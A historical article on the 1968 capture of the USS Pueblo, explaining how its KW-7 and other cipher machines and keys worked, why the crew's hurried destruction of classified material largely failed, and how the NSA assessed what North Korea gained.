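# Emergency destruction of classified equipment in the USS Pueblo and EP-3 Hainan captures

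## Cipher machines, keys and what a captor needs to read a message

On 23 January 1968 North Korean forces seized the USS Pueblo, a US Navy intelligence ship, off the North Korean coast. Of the 83 people aboard, one died in the attack and the rest spent 11 months as prisoners. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller-driven surveillance aircraft, over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed at an airfield on China's Hainan Island. All 24 crew members survived, and China released them after 11 days. Both crews had less than an hour to destroy the secret equipment and papers they carried, and both left much of this material usable.

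### Two kinds of secret

Both the Pueblo and the EP-3E carried communications security (COMSEC) material, which is the machines, keys and rules that keep one's own messages secret. They also carried signals intelligence (SIGINT) material, which is the signals intercepted from others and the tools and papers used to collect them. The EP-3E's SIGINT material included 45 minutes of Chinese naval radio traffic on tape and a laptop with signal-analysis software.

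A captor who obtains cipher material may be able to read American messages. From SIGINT material, it learns which of its own signals the Americans can pick up, and it can then change them. A government that loses a key can issue another, often within hours, but it has no similar remedy once a foreign navy learns how the Americans have been tracking its submarines. Both crews therefore had few ways to protect SIGINT material other than destroying it.

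### How the KW-7 worked

A cipher machine turns readable text into apparent nonsense, and a second machine with the same setting turns it back. That setting, called the key, is secret and can be replaced. Anyone else who has the same model of machine needs only the key to read the message.

The Pueblo had two KW-7 cipher machines. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which designs American ciphers and tries to break foreign ones, developed the KW-7 around 1960 to encrypt teleprinter messages. It weighed about 40 kilograms and sat between the teleprinter and the telegraph line or radio. In *Fifth Lecture*, one of a series of talks to new NSA employees, David Boak (1973) expected the inventory to reach 38,000 by the end of production and said the machine would very nearly fit in a standard safe drawer.

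Teleprinters of the period sent each letter as a group of five bits (ones and zeros). The KW-7 generated its own stream of bits and combined it with the message, writing 0 where the two bits agreed and 1 where they differed. The letter A, for example, leaves the teleprinter as 11000. If the next five bits of the machine's stream are 01101, the radio transmits 10101, the code for Y. The receiving machine generates the same 01101, applies the same rule to 10101, and gets back 11000, or A. An outsider would need to produce the same stream to read the message.

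The KW-7's stream came from fixed electronics and a set of cords, and an operator could change the stream by moving the cords. Crypto Museum's *KW-7*, an online history of the machine, describes a register of 39 cells, each holding one bit, with the bits moving along one place at each step. The first 31 cells had sockets on the front panel, as did the six inputs of each of five small logic circuits. Thirty cords connected the cells to the inputs, leaving socket 31 empty. Some of the circuits fed the output stream, and two of them made the register skip an occasional step, which hinders mathematical analysis.

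The KW-7's thirty cords can go into its thirty sockets in 30 × 29 × 28 × … × 1 ways, or about 2.7 × 10³². Boak describes the obvious attack as trying every possible setting on an intercepted message until plain text appears, and says that designers had to allow for a hundred or more computers doing this for years. A hundred computers, each trying a billion wirings a second, would need about 80 trillion years to try them all. This overstates the machine's security, since some wirings may be equivalent and a good mathematician would look for shortcuts, but it explains why stealing the key was so much more attractive than guessing it.

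Operators took each day's wiring from a key list, a printed sheet of daily settings. NSA also had punched cards available, but customers preferred paper, and Boak was "not sure the user was right". On the first KW-7s, someone had to re-plug all thirty cords by hand while the machine was out of service, a job known as basket weaving. A later version had a removable plug block, so an operator could wire a second block for the next day and swap it in within seconds. The Pueblo carried four blocks for its two machines. A captor who finds an intact block already wired for the next day has that day's key without needing the sheet.

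If two messages use the same stretch of key stream, an analyst can compare them and start to work out both. At the start of each transmission, the KW-7 therefore drew random bits from an electrically noisy component, fed them into its own circuits and sent them to the receiver. Every machine with the day's wiring then moved to the same new starting point. This allowed hundreds of holders to share one key and each originate messages. The random bits gave no protection against a captor with the key, because the machine sent them over the air and anyone who recorded a transmission from its beginning had them too.

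Sharing on that scale makes the loss of a single sheet more damaging, and Boak (1973), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, gives two standard ways to limit the damage. One is compartmentation, giving a key only to the units that have to talk to each other. The other is supersession, replacing a key for all its users. Most keys lasted 24 hours, a few only six, and some three days or longer. If a key might have gone missing, its users replaced it early, in an emergency supersession. Compartments could still be large. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, its study of the Pueblo's losses, three of the KW-7 key lists aboard came from print runs of 600 identical copies each.

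### What an adversary can read

To read a network's KW-7 traffic, an adversary needs the machine, the key and the messages. Suppose a network used one key list throughout November 1967, and an adversary may by now have a KW-7, the November list, recordings of the network's radio traffic that month, or some combination of these.

| The adversary has | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Machine only | Nothing, though it can study how the cipher works. |
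| Key list only | Nothing. The sheet gives cord positions, with no clue to the circuits behind the sockets. |
| Recordings only | No text. It can see when stations sent messages and how long they were, because the KW-7 transmitted nothing in between. |
| Machine and key list | None of November's messages, having kept no copy of them. With a key still in use, it could read new messages as it picked them up. |
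| Machine and recordings | Nothing, unless it finds the right wiring or a mathematical shortcut. |
| Key list and recordings | Nothing yet, but everything as soon as it gets a machine. |
| All three | Every recorded message that any holder sent with that key. |

A captor without a working KW-7 could build an equivalent if it knew the circuits well enough, and the repair manual described them. Crypto Museum reports that decades later an enthusiast named John Savard used about ten pages of the declassified manual to reconstruct, with reasonable certainty, the circuit that generated the key stream.

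Boak (1973) points out that a captured key is useless to an enemy that has not already recorded the messages encrypted with it, and that it is rather expensive to intercept messages in the hope that their key will later be lost, for example by blowing off a flight deck. Some captors do not recognise what they have. During the Korean War, American troops abandoned partly smashed cipher machines in Seoul. When they retook the area three days later, the machines were still in a pile behind the signals centre. The North Koreans had evidently searched the place for things they could use, such as ammunition.

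NSA judged that North Korea in 1968 could not intercept and store American traffic in anything like the necessary volume, but that the Soviet Union could and did, on a massive scale. A government that captures a ship may therefore have no use for the keys itself, but its ally may have years of recorded messages that the keys could help it read.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The first row of the table reads "nothing" by design. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* advises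 designers to assume that the enemy has the system and to rely entirely on the secrecy of the key.

NSA built the KW-7, a tactical cipher machine for forward units, on the assumption that some would be lost. Eight had already gone missing in Southeast Asia before the Pueblo was captured, and four of those were presumed compromised. NSA concluded that the loss of the Pueblo's machines had no direct effect on the security of American messages, but that possession of a KW-7 gave an enemy an immediate means of exploiting any key list it might acquire. This mattered because the US Navy's John Walker had started selling key lists to the Soviet Union the month before the capture.

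The KW-7 did not meet Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes. Its thirty cords had a new arrangement every day, which was too much to memorise, so the keys were kept on paper. Losing the electronics alone would not have exposed the messages, because reading them also required the keys, but the Pueblo carried those too. A few current key lists were in the cipher room with the machines, and most of the other keys were in a safe in the passageway outside the officers' wardroom.

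NSA kept its machines classified, and in a second volume of lectures, written in 1981, Boak describes the dispute over whether it should. Those who wanted to relax the rules argued that NSA designed every machine in the expectation of losing it, so little was left to protect. The other side replied that a machine might never be lost, or might not be lost early, and that a loss might benefit only one or two of some 160 countries. Also, an attacker cannot begin a mathematical attack without knowing how the cipher works, and none of the American designs had been proved to resist such an attack, apart from true one-time systems, which never reuse any key. NSA then had evidence of enemies obtaining only about half of the types in use. The cautious side seems to have the stronger argument. Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about what a designer may rely on, and it gives no reason to hand over the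 machine.

### Old keys and old recordings

Supersession protects later messages only. Suppose a foreign listening station tapes a message that a ship sends on 10 November. The tape holds the message added to a key stream produced by that day's wiring. Every operator on the network changes the wiring at midnight, but a year later, anyone who puts the old wiring into a KW-7 and plays the tape from the start can reproduce the stream and recover the message.

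An expired key is nearly useless by the next day to the network that used it, but it remains valuable to anyone who recorded the encrypted messages for as long as their contents matter. Most tactical messages are worthless after a few days or weeks, while a war plan may stay valuable for years.

Navy rules required key holders to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, but on 23 January 1968 the Pueblo still had keys for November and December 1967. NSA estimated that those keys put about 117,000 messages at risk. The estimate excludes the KW-7 networks, for which the agency had no figures, only a report that volume was "high" in most of them. The Pueblo also carried cipher-machine keys for February and March, but these exposed no messages because the networks received replacements before the keys were due to take effect.

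### Destruction in a hurry

A crew cannot destroy tapes of intercepted messages that others already hold, so it can only deny the captor the keys and the machines. Destroying these in the time left before capture is called emergency destruction. The table suggests destroying the keys first, including expired ones, then the manuals and the machines.

Burning destroys classified material thoroughly if there is enough air and somewhere for the smoke to go. Shredding works when the pieces are small enough; by 1981, one of NSA's limits was 1.2 by 13 millimetres. Jettison means throwing material overboard or out of an aircraft so that it is lost at sea, but the material may survive in the water. After a sailor threw a cipher handbook off an aircraft carrier, NSA kept another copy in a tank of salt water for about a year and found no sign of deterioration.

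Later machines held the key as numbers in a memory, and an operator could zeroize them, which was a quicker way to erase the key and left the hardware intact. The KG-84, which replaced most KW-7s from 1988 and flew on the EP-3E, worked this way. In a KW-7 of the Pueblo's day, the cords physically held the key, and the nearest equivalent to zeroizing was to take out the plug block and pull it apart by hand.

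According to Crypto Museum, the KW-7 had 14 plug-in circuit boards, and the ones that held the secret logic had red labels so that operators would know which to remove and destroy first. Operators could not remove the two boards nearest the front until they had pulled every plug from the plugboard.

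## How the Pueblo's crew tried to destroy its secrets

Red labels marked the KW-7 circuit boards that operators were to destroy first. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat*, the Pueblo had no rapid-destruction system, only fire axes, sledgehammers, two slow paper shredders and a small incinerator.

### Preparation

Time's *The Pueblo* reports that the captain, Commander Lloyd Bucher, repeatedly asked for a system to destroy the electronic equipment while overseeing the ship's conversion from an Army freighter, but the Navy refused. The Navy also would not pay for an incinerator. *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)* (Cox, 2018), an account by the head of the Navy's historical office, says that Bucher bought one with money from the crew's welfare fund. It stood where gunfire could reach it and could not burn thick publications quickly.

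In Japan, Bucher asked his admiral for TNT charges to sink the ship in an emergency. Walker, a military-history writer with the same name as the spy, says the admiral offered thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel. Bucher turned it down as extremely hazardous and against Navy regulations. Cox points out that without charges, sinking the ship would have taken about two hours and cut the power to its radios.

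The crew could have rehearsed emergency destruction with the tools it had, but it never did so aboard the Pueblo, according to Johnson's NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1995). Heavy seas and ice partly excuse this, since they kept most of the men sick in their bunks for much of the voyage. An NSA report quoted in Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) criticised Bucher for not following through on his equipment requests and for not "ensuring that his men knew what to do in an emergency." The criticism about training seems fairer, because Bucher had asked for equipment several times but could have held a drill without anyone's approval.

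The ship had a written plan, called an emergency destruction bill, that assigned tasks to particular men. It assigned nobody to the safe outside the officers' wardroom, where most of the keys were. It also assumed that the captain would already have sounded general quarters, the alarm that sends every sailor to his battle station. Bucher delayed the alarm to avoid provoking the first North Korean ship, and the men were not in the places the plan required when the order to destroy came.

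Bucher did not know how much there was to destroy because the Navy had decided he had no "need to know" what was in the research space, the closed compartment where communications technicians intercepted signals. Lieutenant Stephen Harris ran the technicians' detachment, but the Navy had not made clear how authority was divided between him and Bucher. There was also no secure line from the research space to the bridge.

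### What was aboard

Before the Pueblo left Japan, the Navy's command there told it which cipher material to keep and which to put ashore, to limit the damage if the ship was captured. The table lists the main items still aboard on 23 January, according to NSA's reconstruction.

| Item | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| KL-47 | 1 | Older machine with wired, rotating wheels (rotors), for enciphering a text before transmission |
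| KW-7 | 2 | Two-way teleprinter links |
| KWR-37 | 3 | Receiving the Navy's intelligence broadcast |
| KG-14 | 4 | Working with a KWR-37 to receive other fleet broadcasts |
| Spare-parts kits | Several | Replacement parts, including circuit elements for the KW-7, KWR-37 and KG-14 |
| Maintenance manuals | 7 | Circuit diagrams and repair instructions, three of them for the KW-7 |
| Books of key cards | 36 | Daily keys for the KWR-37 and KG-14 |
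| Key lists | 22 | Daily keys for the KW-7 and KL-47 |

Nobody aboard the Pueblo could use its four KG-14 cipher machines, because the command had told the ship to keep the machines and their spare parts but to put the current keys and operating instructions ashore. The crew later had to smash ten cipher machines, including these four unusable ones.

The ship also carried far more keys than authorised. Its authorised stock for January to March 1968 was 219 pieces of paper: 15 single-sheet key lists and six books of 34 cards each. If the other books were the same size, the 36 books aboard held 1,224 cards. The count of 22 key lists aboard may be too low. NSA's tally of expired lists alone comes to 22 (17 for November and five for December), so the count seems to exclude current and future lists.

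The expired keys were still aboard partly because the Navy had mailed the ship a list authorising their destruction and the Post Office returned it undelivered. Even without the list, the Navy required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. The November keys were therefore almost four weeks overdue when the Pueblo sailed from Japan on 10 January. The December keys became due for destruction at sea, eight days before the capture.

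The SIGINT papers were even bulkier. Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*, counts more than 500 documents and pieces of equipment, as well as about 8,000 messages that the crew had copied from the intelligence broadcast. NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment*, a companion to the study of the cipher losses, adds material that no inventory listed: 20 to 24 bags of waste paper waiting to be burned, and personal notebooks in which at least eight technicians kept highly classified notes for work and for promotion exams. Some of the secret papers lay on desks and shelves, because the whole research space counted as secure.

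### From the first approach to the boarding

Around noon on 23 January, a North Korean submarine chaser approached the Pueblo, asked it to identify itself and told it to stop. Soviet ships had often harassed such missions without attacking, and Bucher had no warning that this encounter would be different. He turned for the open sea. Torpedo boats joined the chase, and he spent about two hours manoeuvring and stalling for time.

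Fairly early, Bucher told the crew to prepare for emergency destruction, but he withheld the order to begin. Men in the research space started anyway, five or six minutes before the order reached them. Johnson writes that a non-commissioned officer there had disobeyed Bucher, and that Bucher gave the order "very tardily", after the North Koreans had opened fire. The two Korean linguists aboard could not follow rapid military speech. According to Mobley, NSA believed that qualified linguists would have understood that the patrol boats were moving into position to fire 20 minutes before the first shots.

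Johnson puts the boarding at 14:45. Counting back from there through the intervals in NSA's cryptographic assessment gives rough times for the rest:

- 13:40 to 13:50: the North Koreans fire their first salvo of small arms, and Bucher orders the destruction.
- 13:55 to 14:00: men begin to empty the safe outside the wardroom.
- About 14:15: gunfire wounds several of them, and the work there practically stops.
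- 14:45: North Korean troops board.

By this timeline, the crew had about an hour between the order and the boarding. NSA's own estimates of the time available are shorter, at 30 to 45 minutes for the cipher machines and 20 to 40 minutes for the SIGINT papers. The differences are unsurprising because the agency built its chronology from interviews held eleven months later.

The technicians first burned papers in two or three ordinary Navy waste cans in and around the research space. The crew had closed the hatches for battle and the compartments had little ventilation, so smoke soon filled them. The men moved the cans to the open deck and kept burning papers there, in view of the North Korean gunners and a few feet from the safe that held the keys.

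The man responsible for those keys was in the operating spaces when the order came, and he stayed there about ten minutes before going to the safe. He later said he took out all the key lists and burned them himself. Sailors whose battle stations were nearby came to help, but most had never been allowed into the research space and could not tell one kind of cipher document from another. They tore up whatever they found and burned some of it. Two weighted bags from the safe, made to be thrown overboard, stayed on the deck.

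Attempts to throw material overboard were no more successful elsewhere on the ship. Men packed nearly everything from Harris's office into weighted bags, then used laundry bags and mattress covers when these ran out, but they got only one bag over the side. North Korean gunners fired at anyone who tried to push things through a porthole, and the men were then ordered to stop trying. This was partly because of the gunfire and partly because the water was only 34 fathoms (62 metres) deep, while the technicians believed that Navy regulations required 100 fathoms (183 metres). The North Koreans later claimed to have recovered the one bag, which gives some support to the depth rule. Even so, bags on the seabed would have been harder to retrieve than bags left on board, because the North Koreans would have needed divers to reach them.

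By this time the ship had stopped trying to escape. Johnson writes that a warrant officer, Lacy, overrode Bucher and stopped it, after which it moved slowly towards the port of Wonsan under escort. According to Cox, Bucher himself ordered a stop near the edge of North Korean territorial waters to gain time for the destruction, and the North Koreans responded with a heavy barrage and another attempt to board.

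About half an hour before the boarding, gunfire hit the group working near the safe. It mortally wounded Fireman Duane Hodges, one of the main people destroying the keys, and injured several others. This may have been the barrage drawn by Bucher's attempt to gain time, in which case the attempt lost the crew its remaining time. Work on the keys and papers never resumed effectively. The work at the safe had lasted 15 to 20 minutes, with about ten minutes of burning, and NSA put the total effective time at 10 to 15 minutes.

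In the research space, men tore up papers and scattered them. They emptied some of the bags into the passageway outside to burn the contents, but nobody lit the pile. They began destroying the personal notebooks but soon stopped to give priority to the long rolls of messages from the intelligence broadcast. When the North Koreans came aboard, torn and whole papers covered the deck of the research space and the passageway, and one or two full bags remained there. NSA estimated that the North Koreans got 50 to 80 per cent of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how much of the torn paper the North Koreans could piece together.

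### Which keys the crew destroyed

From the crew's descriptions, NSA could identify two of the 36 books of key cards as destroyed, and probably part of a third. Sailors also remembered thick yellow publications, which NSA took to be a type of cipher pad. It estimated that the crew had destroyed four to eight of the 13 aboard. It could not estimate how many key lists had been destroyed.

The custodian's statement that he burned every list does not fit well with the other accounts. Crewmen described someone destroying white envelopes from the safe, and NSA believed the envelopes held key lists. This happened after gunfire had wounded the men on deck, well after the custodian said he had finished. He may have burned some lists and thought they were all of them.

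The technicians in the cipher room also handed out their keys and operating instructions to be burned. These ended up in the same pile as the contents of the safe, and nobody could say what became of them.

NSA could confirm the destruction of only three documents, the January editions of codes and related papers in the radio room, a separate compartment. When the order came, someone there tied them to a toolbox and threw it overboard. This was probably the best emergency destruction on the ship, because it required only a heavy object and a piece of line, and the men could later say exactly which documents had gone.

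Because the crew could not say which keys they had burned, NSA had to assume that North Korea might have all of them. Its findings on the keys therefore describe a worst case, and the crew had probably burned some of the material that NSA counted as lost.

### What hammers and axes did to the machines

The cipher technicians mostly knocked components off circuit boards and let them drop to the deck. The crew threw a few boards out through a porthole, but no complete machines, spare-parts kits or manuals.

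The men spent 15 to 20 minutes on the KL-47 and its four sets of rotors. They broke the rotors' plastic bodies, cut some of the wiring, and used a sledgehammer and a fire axe on the keyboard, the printer and the mechanism that turned the rotors. One crewman thought the North Koreans could never get it working. NSA agreed that the rotors would be very hard to restore, but thought an engineer could still see how the machine worked and might be able to rebuild it. The KL-47 was also the least important machine to keep from a captor, because thousands had been in use for more than a decade and NSA was almost certain that the Soviet Union already understood the design.

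Technicians pulled the classified boards out of all three KWR-37 receivers and piled them on the deck. They first tried to break the boards up with a sledgehammer and an axe, but the cipher room was too crowded for anyone to swing them properly. They switched to a chipping hammer, a small tool for removing paint and rust, to smash the vacuum tubes and knock off components. They broke some other boards with a ball-peen hammer against the raised sill of the doorway.

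Each receiver's card reader also had a removable insert with printed wiring that only American holders had. Reading the broadcast required both this insert and the day's key card. The men peeled the printed wiring off its metal plate, hammered both parts, and left the pieces in the room. NSA thought a captor could reconstruct the wiring from them. One receiver's cabinet and drawer survived almost intact, though its card reader was battered.

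**KG-14.** The crew took every board out of the four KG-14s and knocked the modules off with small hammers. (A module is a small package of components plugged into or soldered onto a board.) They smashed only some of the modules. They hit the card readers on the two upper machines with a sledgehammer, but not those on the two lower ones. They left two of the four chassis and all four power supplies untouched. A crewman thought the North Koreans got two of the machines in very good condition. No one could confirm that any particular classified part was destroyed.

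**KW-7.** The men took one KW-7 out of its mounting and set it on the deck. They removed most of its boards, knocked the modules off them, punched holes all over the front panel with the point of a fire axe, and smashed the two plug blocks with a hammer. They did nothing more to the loose modules or bare boards, and did not open the bottom of the machine or cut its wiring. The two boards left inside held stages of the shift register and the logic that combined them into the key stream. They were probably the two front boards that the plugs held in place. The crewman who described the work thought this KW-7 was "pretty thoroughly smashed".

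The technicians reached the other KW-7 last, when the North Koreans were already aboard. It had probably been carrying the teleprinter link to Kamiseya, a Navy station in Japan. The radioman kept the station informed until he had to go off the air to destroy cipher material. By now nobody could find a sledgehammer, an axe or a chipping hammer. The men pulled out the boards, again leaving the same two inside, and threw them against the opposite wall with their modules still attached. They tugged at the connecting cords, probably without breaking any. They smashed the plug blocks but left the chassis undamaged. A crewman thought the machine would work again once somebody replaced the plug block.

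The crew left the spare parts untouched because time was short and the radioman was in the way. The kits for the KWR-37 and the KG-14 were under the position from which he was calling Kamiseya for help.

Three technicians tried to destroy the manuals, which were on a shelf in the research space because they did not fit in the cipher room. They ripped out pages, tore them up and dropped the pieces on the floor. One technician estimated that they tore up three or three and a half of the seven manuals. They burned none. NSA concluded that at least two of the KW-7 manuals were probably never torn, because a crewman later saw that the North Koreans had pages from them.

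The interception equipment survived best. Up to eleven men were in the research space, with a few axes and sledgehammers, some small hammers and chair legs. They beat on the front panels of receivers bolted into racks, which bent the panels and jammed the receivers in place. By the time they realised they were barely damaging the insides, they could no longer pull the receivers out to reach them. Cox says that sledgehammers broke on this equipment and that axes did only a little better. NSA estimated that the crew damaged about 5 per cent of it beyond repair.

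### Why a captor could rebuild the machines

The layout of a circuit board shows most of what an engineer needs to know to repair it. The printed wiring shows how the components connect, and the empty places show where each module goes. A module that comes off in one piece still works, or at least lets an engineer measure what it does. So if a technician knocks twenty modules off a board and leaves everything on the floor, the captor has all the parts needed to repair it.

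The captor could also combine parts from the two KW-7s aboard. The machine that the men attacked first had a ruined front panel, but the other had a sound chassis. Its boards had hit a wall with their modules in place, and a repairer could replace any broken ones from the first machine or the untouched spares. Both machines still contained the two boards with the essential key-stream circuits. The only parts that the crew had smashed on both were the plug blocks, which simply connect sockets with wire, so an engineer with the manual could make another.

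To keep an enemy from assembling a working machine out of surviving parts, a crew has to destroy the same essential part in every copy, spares included. The Pueblo's technicians instead damaged different parts in different machines, so every machine was seriously damaged but nearly every part survived in at least one of them. NSA thought it highly probable that the North Koreans could assemble at least one working KW-7, KWR-37 and KG-14. The visible damage, broken cases and a floor covered in parts, was a poor guide to whether the machines could be rebuilt.

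### How well the crew performed

The first public account, a flattering one, appeared in the New York Times on 4 February 1968. Citing members of Congress among its sources, the paper reported that Bucher and some of his men had locked themselves in and thrown secret papers and equipment through a porthole for at least 45 minutes. The story, reprinted in Papers Past's *Pueblo Commander Destroyed Secrets*, spread worldwide while the crew was in prison and could not correct it. The later interviews support very little of it except the length of time.

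NSA's two assessments of the destruction seem to conflict, but both can be right because they mostly describe different people. The cryptographic assessment praised "a very concentrated and noteworthy effort" by the men who attacked the cipher machines, given the short time and the tools at hand. The companion assessment says that the destruction took place in "almost total confusion". The cipher technicians knew their machines and worked on them until after the North Koreans had boarded. The confusion was worst in the destruction of papers, where nobody was in charge and many of the helpers could not recognise what they were holding. Despite praising the technicians' effort, the cryptographic assessment concluded that the captor could rebuild most of what they had attacked.

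Harris should have been directing them, but Station HYPO quotes him as admitting to investigators, "I didn't pay any attention to the emergency destruction". He had been monitoring the messages to Kamiseya because he worried that his men might send something unauthorised while senior officers were following every word. His worry was understandable, but a leak on an encrypted circuit to a Navy station was a much smaller danger than the capture of the ship's secrets.

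Bucher said he had never imagined needing the plan. The reporter Richard Halloran quotes his testimony to the Navy's court of inquiry: "I never considered I would ever be attacked on this mission." According to Cox, Bucher asked during the attack how the destruction was going and his men assured him that it was going well, but he had no real idea how much was left. The crew's assurances were probably sincere. Several men told the interviewers that they had done their best and that the equipment "looked pretty well smashed up", as it did from the front.

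Later writers disagree about who or what was most at fault. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, blames the failure largely on inadequate destruction equipment. Mobley thinks the Navy was right to fault the men aboard for not planning and training. The court of inquiry wanted to try both Bucher and Harris, but the Secretary of the Navy dropped all the charges.

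For the machines, the equipment explanation is the stronger one. Even a well-drilled team would have struggled to pulverise ten cipher machines with hammers in a crowded room, although it might have first thrown the two most important KW-7 boards out of a porthole. That explanation is weaker for paper, because the authorised keys came to about 219 sheets and cards, and two men who knew where to find them could have burned them in a waste can in the ten minutes the crew spent burning material.

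NSA similarly concluded that if the ship had carried only authorised material, and if the crew had been assigned tasks and had practised them, the damage to American cryptography "would have been negligible". This seems right for the keys, but it does not hold for the SIGINT papers. The Pueblo was carrying hundreds of those with permission, and the ship had no plan that would have let the crew burn them in an hour.

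## What North Korea gained from the Pueblo and how the United States responded

North Korea held the Pueblo's 82 survivors until 23 December 1968, and they were the only Americans who knew how much the crew had failed to destroy. NSA therefore had to assume the worst in its first damage assessment, an official estimate of what North Korea had obtained and could do with it, issued in May 1968. NSA and Navy teams debriefed the men from 26 December to 10 January, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Carter (1969), in *NSA Damage Assessment Report Concerning the Loss of the USS Pueblo*, then gave the government's intelligence chiefs a final assessment to replace the first. Marshall Carter, NSA's director, had already told the Pentagon that the damage would probably match the worst case, according to *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, a chapter of an internal NSA history.

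### Replacing the keys

On 24 January, the day after the capture, the United States ordered everyone who held the same January keys as the Pueblo for the KW-7, the KL-47 and the intelligence broadcast to stop using them at once. It also replaced the February and March editions before they took effect.

The ship's tactical codes were harder to withdraw. They included voice codes and an authentication system, a table of challenges and replies that radio operators use to check that they are talking to their own side. Replacements were not ready, so units had orders to use the codes as little as possible until new ones arrived. The replacement was complete by 1 March, so the February codes stayed in limited use for weeks while North Korea probably had copies. NSA saw no sign that anyone exploited them. It argued that an enemy reading the codes in Vietnam would have shown advance knowledge of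 American missions. This argument is fairly weak, because a careful enemy would avoid acting on everything it learned.

Replacing key material on this scale mostly involves printing and delivery. A single edition of the key cards for one Navy broadcast, from Cam Ranh Bay in Vietnam, consisted of 1,700 copies.

### The interrogations

Meanwhile, the North Koreans were questioning the crew. *Spy Ship Pueblo* (Prados and Cheevers, 2014) reports that the captors tortured, beat and nearly starved the men. The Navy concluded that the abuse was official policy and that the guards limited it to avoid killing or permanently injuring anyone.

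The Pueblo was the crew's home base, so it carried their service records. The interrogators knew which subjects to ask each man about because the records listed his training and earlier postings.

One technician tried to mislead his interrogators about the KW-7. In his first session he drew simplified diagrams with errors and missing details, and his questioners did not notice. Later a North Korean electronics specialist pointed out the mistakes and told him to draw better diagrams. When the technician said he could not remember much about the circuits that generated the key stream, the specialist produced their diagrams from the captured repair manual and asked him to explain the symbols. They spent a long time on these circuits. The technician also sketched the plug block and a key list, and described how and when operators changed the key.

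The interrogators ran the sessions on the other machines in much the same way, but without the manuals on the table. The man who explained the KWR-37 broadcast receiver described the logic on every circuit board. When he started explaining basic electronics, the specialist interrupted to say he already knew it. The interrogators also wanted to know the position of every key on the KL-47's keyboard.

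The North Koreans learned much less about machines that were not aboard. They had a list of other American cipher equipment, probably compiled from captured papers, and asked about at least nine items on it. For the KW-26, another teleprinter machine, they obtained little more than sketches of the outside. They apparently stopped pressing a man once they believed he did not know the answer.

NSA estimated that the interrogations saved the North Koreans three to six months of technical analysis, though it acknowledged that this was hard to judge. Nearly all of the saving came from the maintenance technicians, because the operators could only describe simple procedures that the captured instructions already set out. NSA also found that the technicians had apparently revealed nothing that the North Koreans could not eventually have worked out from the hardware or the manuals.

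That finding suggests that the prisoners' disclosures did less damage than the loss of the manuals. If the crew had burned the manuals, the specialist could have checked a false diagram only against damaged boards, and the technician's claim of a poor memory might have held up longer.

### Could North Korea rebuild the machines?

NSA concluded that North Korea now understood the working principles of all four types of cipher machine. It had direct evidence for this, since crewmen had explained the designs in detail and one had seen pages of the KW-7 manuals in North Korean hands. NSA also judged that the captors could probably rebuild a KW-7, a KWR-37 and a KG-14, but it inferred this from the parts, spares and manuals left aboard. No crewman reported seeing a rebuilt machine.

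An NSA experiment supports the inference. According to an excerpt from Jack Cheevers's book on the capture, reprinted by Station HYPO, investigators struck similar machines with sledgehammers and fire axes, copying the force and number of blows the crew had described. The circuit boards mostly withstood the blows, and the investigators could reassemble some smashed components in as little as half an hour.

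During the interrogations, the specialist showed the KW-7 technician a page from the manual on tracing faults in the key generator, along with a print-out that differed from the one in the manual. He asked what would be wrong with a KW-7 that produced it. The technician did not help him. NSA drew no conclusion from this, but someone trying to repair a real machine might ask such a question, since a reader with only the manual would have no second print-out.

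North Korea publicised many of the secret intelligence papers, but never displayed the cipher equipment or showed the crew more than a few diagrams. NSA took this to mean that the North Koreans understood the equipment's importance and wanted to hide how much they had learned. That may be right, but they may also have publicised the papers because documents about spying make better propaganda than equipment.

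Some of the four designs were more serious losses than others. NSA had no record of any earlier compromise of the KG-14, and the United States had given it only to Britain, Canada and Australia. Without a captured machine, a Soviet codebreaker attacking KG-14 messages would first have had to deduce how the machine worked from its output, which NSA expected to take years of costly work. NSA said the KW-7 was probably the best machine of its kind in the world, but many more people already had access to it, because the United States had given or was giving the design to every NATO country, as well as Australia and New Zealand.

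### The November and December keys

NSA did not learn until the debriefings that the ship had still been carrying its expired keys for November and December 1967. The list authorising their destruction had been returned undelivered, but the Navy's standing rule still required the custodian to destroy the keys on time and report it.

In January 1968 officials in Washington knew of the rule and knew that the Pueblo had an experienced custodian, and they assumed he had followed it. So they ordered no review of file copies of the November and December traffic to see what an enemy with the keys could have learned. By the time the crew came home, much of the broadcast traffic no longer existed in American files. In its *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), NSA conceded that it could not evaluate the damage.

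The assumption looks careless in hindsight, because it could have been checked. The custodian's report on the November keys was due in mid-December, more than a month before the capture, and the returned envelope was a second warning that the normal procedure had broken down. NSA's assessments do not mention anyone looking for the report. A rule that treated every key issued to the ship as lost until proven otherwise would have triggered the review while the files still existed.

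The NSA could at least count most of the messages that the old keys exposed. The KW-37 in the table is the broadcast system that included the KWR-37 receiver.

| System | November networks | December networks | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KW-37 intelligence broadcast | 1 | 1 | 26,000 to 28,000 |
| KW-37 fleet broadcasts | 8 | 0 | 65,000 |
| KG-14 fleet broadcasts | 8 | 0 | 21,000 |
| KL-47 | 12 | 3 | 4,124 |
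| KW-7 | 5 | 2 | Not counted |

The counted rows add up to NSA's total of about 117,000 messages. Nearly three-quarters of these went out on the fleet broadcasts, which carried operational, logistical and administrative traffic to ships at classifications up to secret. The KW-7 traffic, which has no count in the table, may have been just as important. One KW-7 key list, with only 50 copies, served a top-secret SIGINT network whose volume the Navy described as "high".

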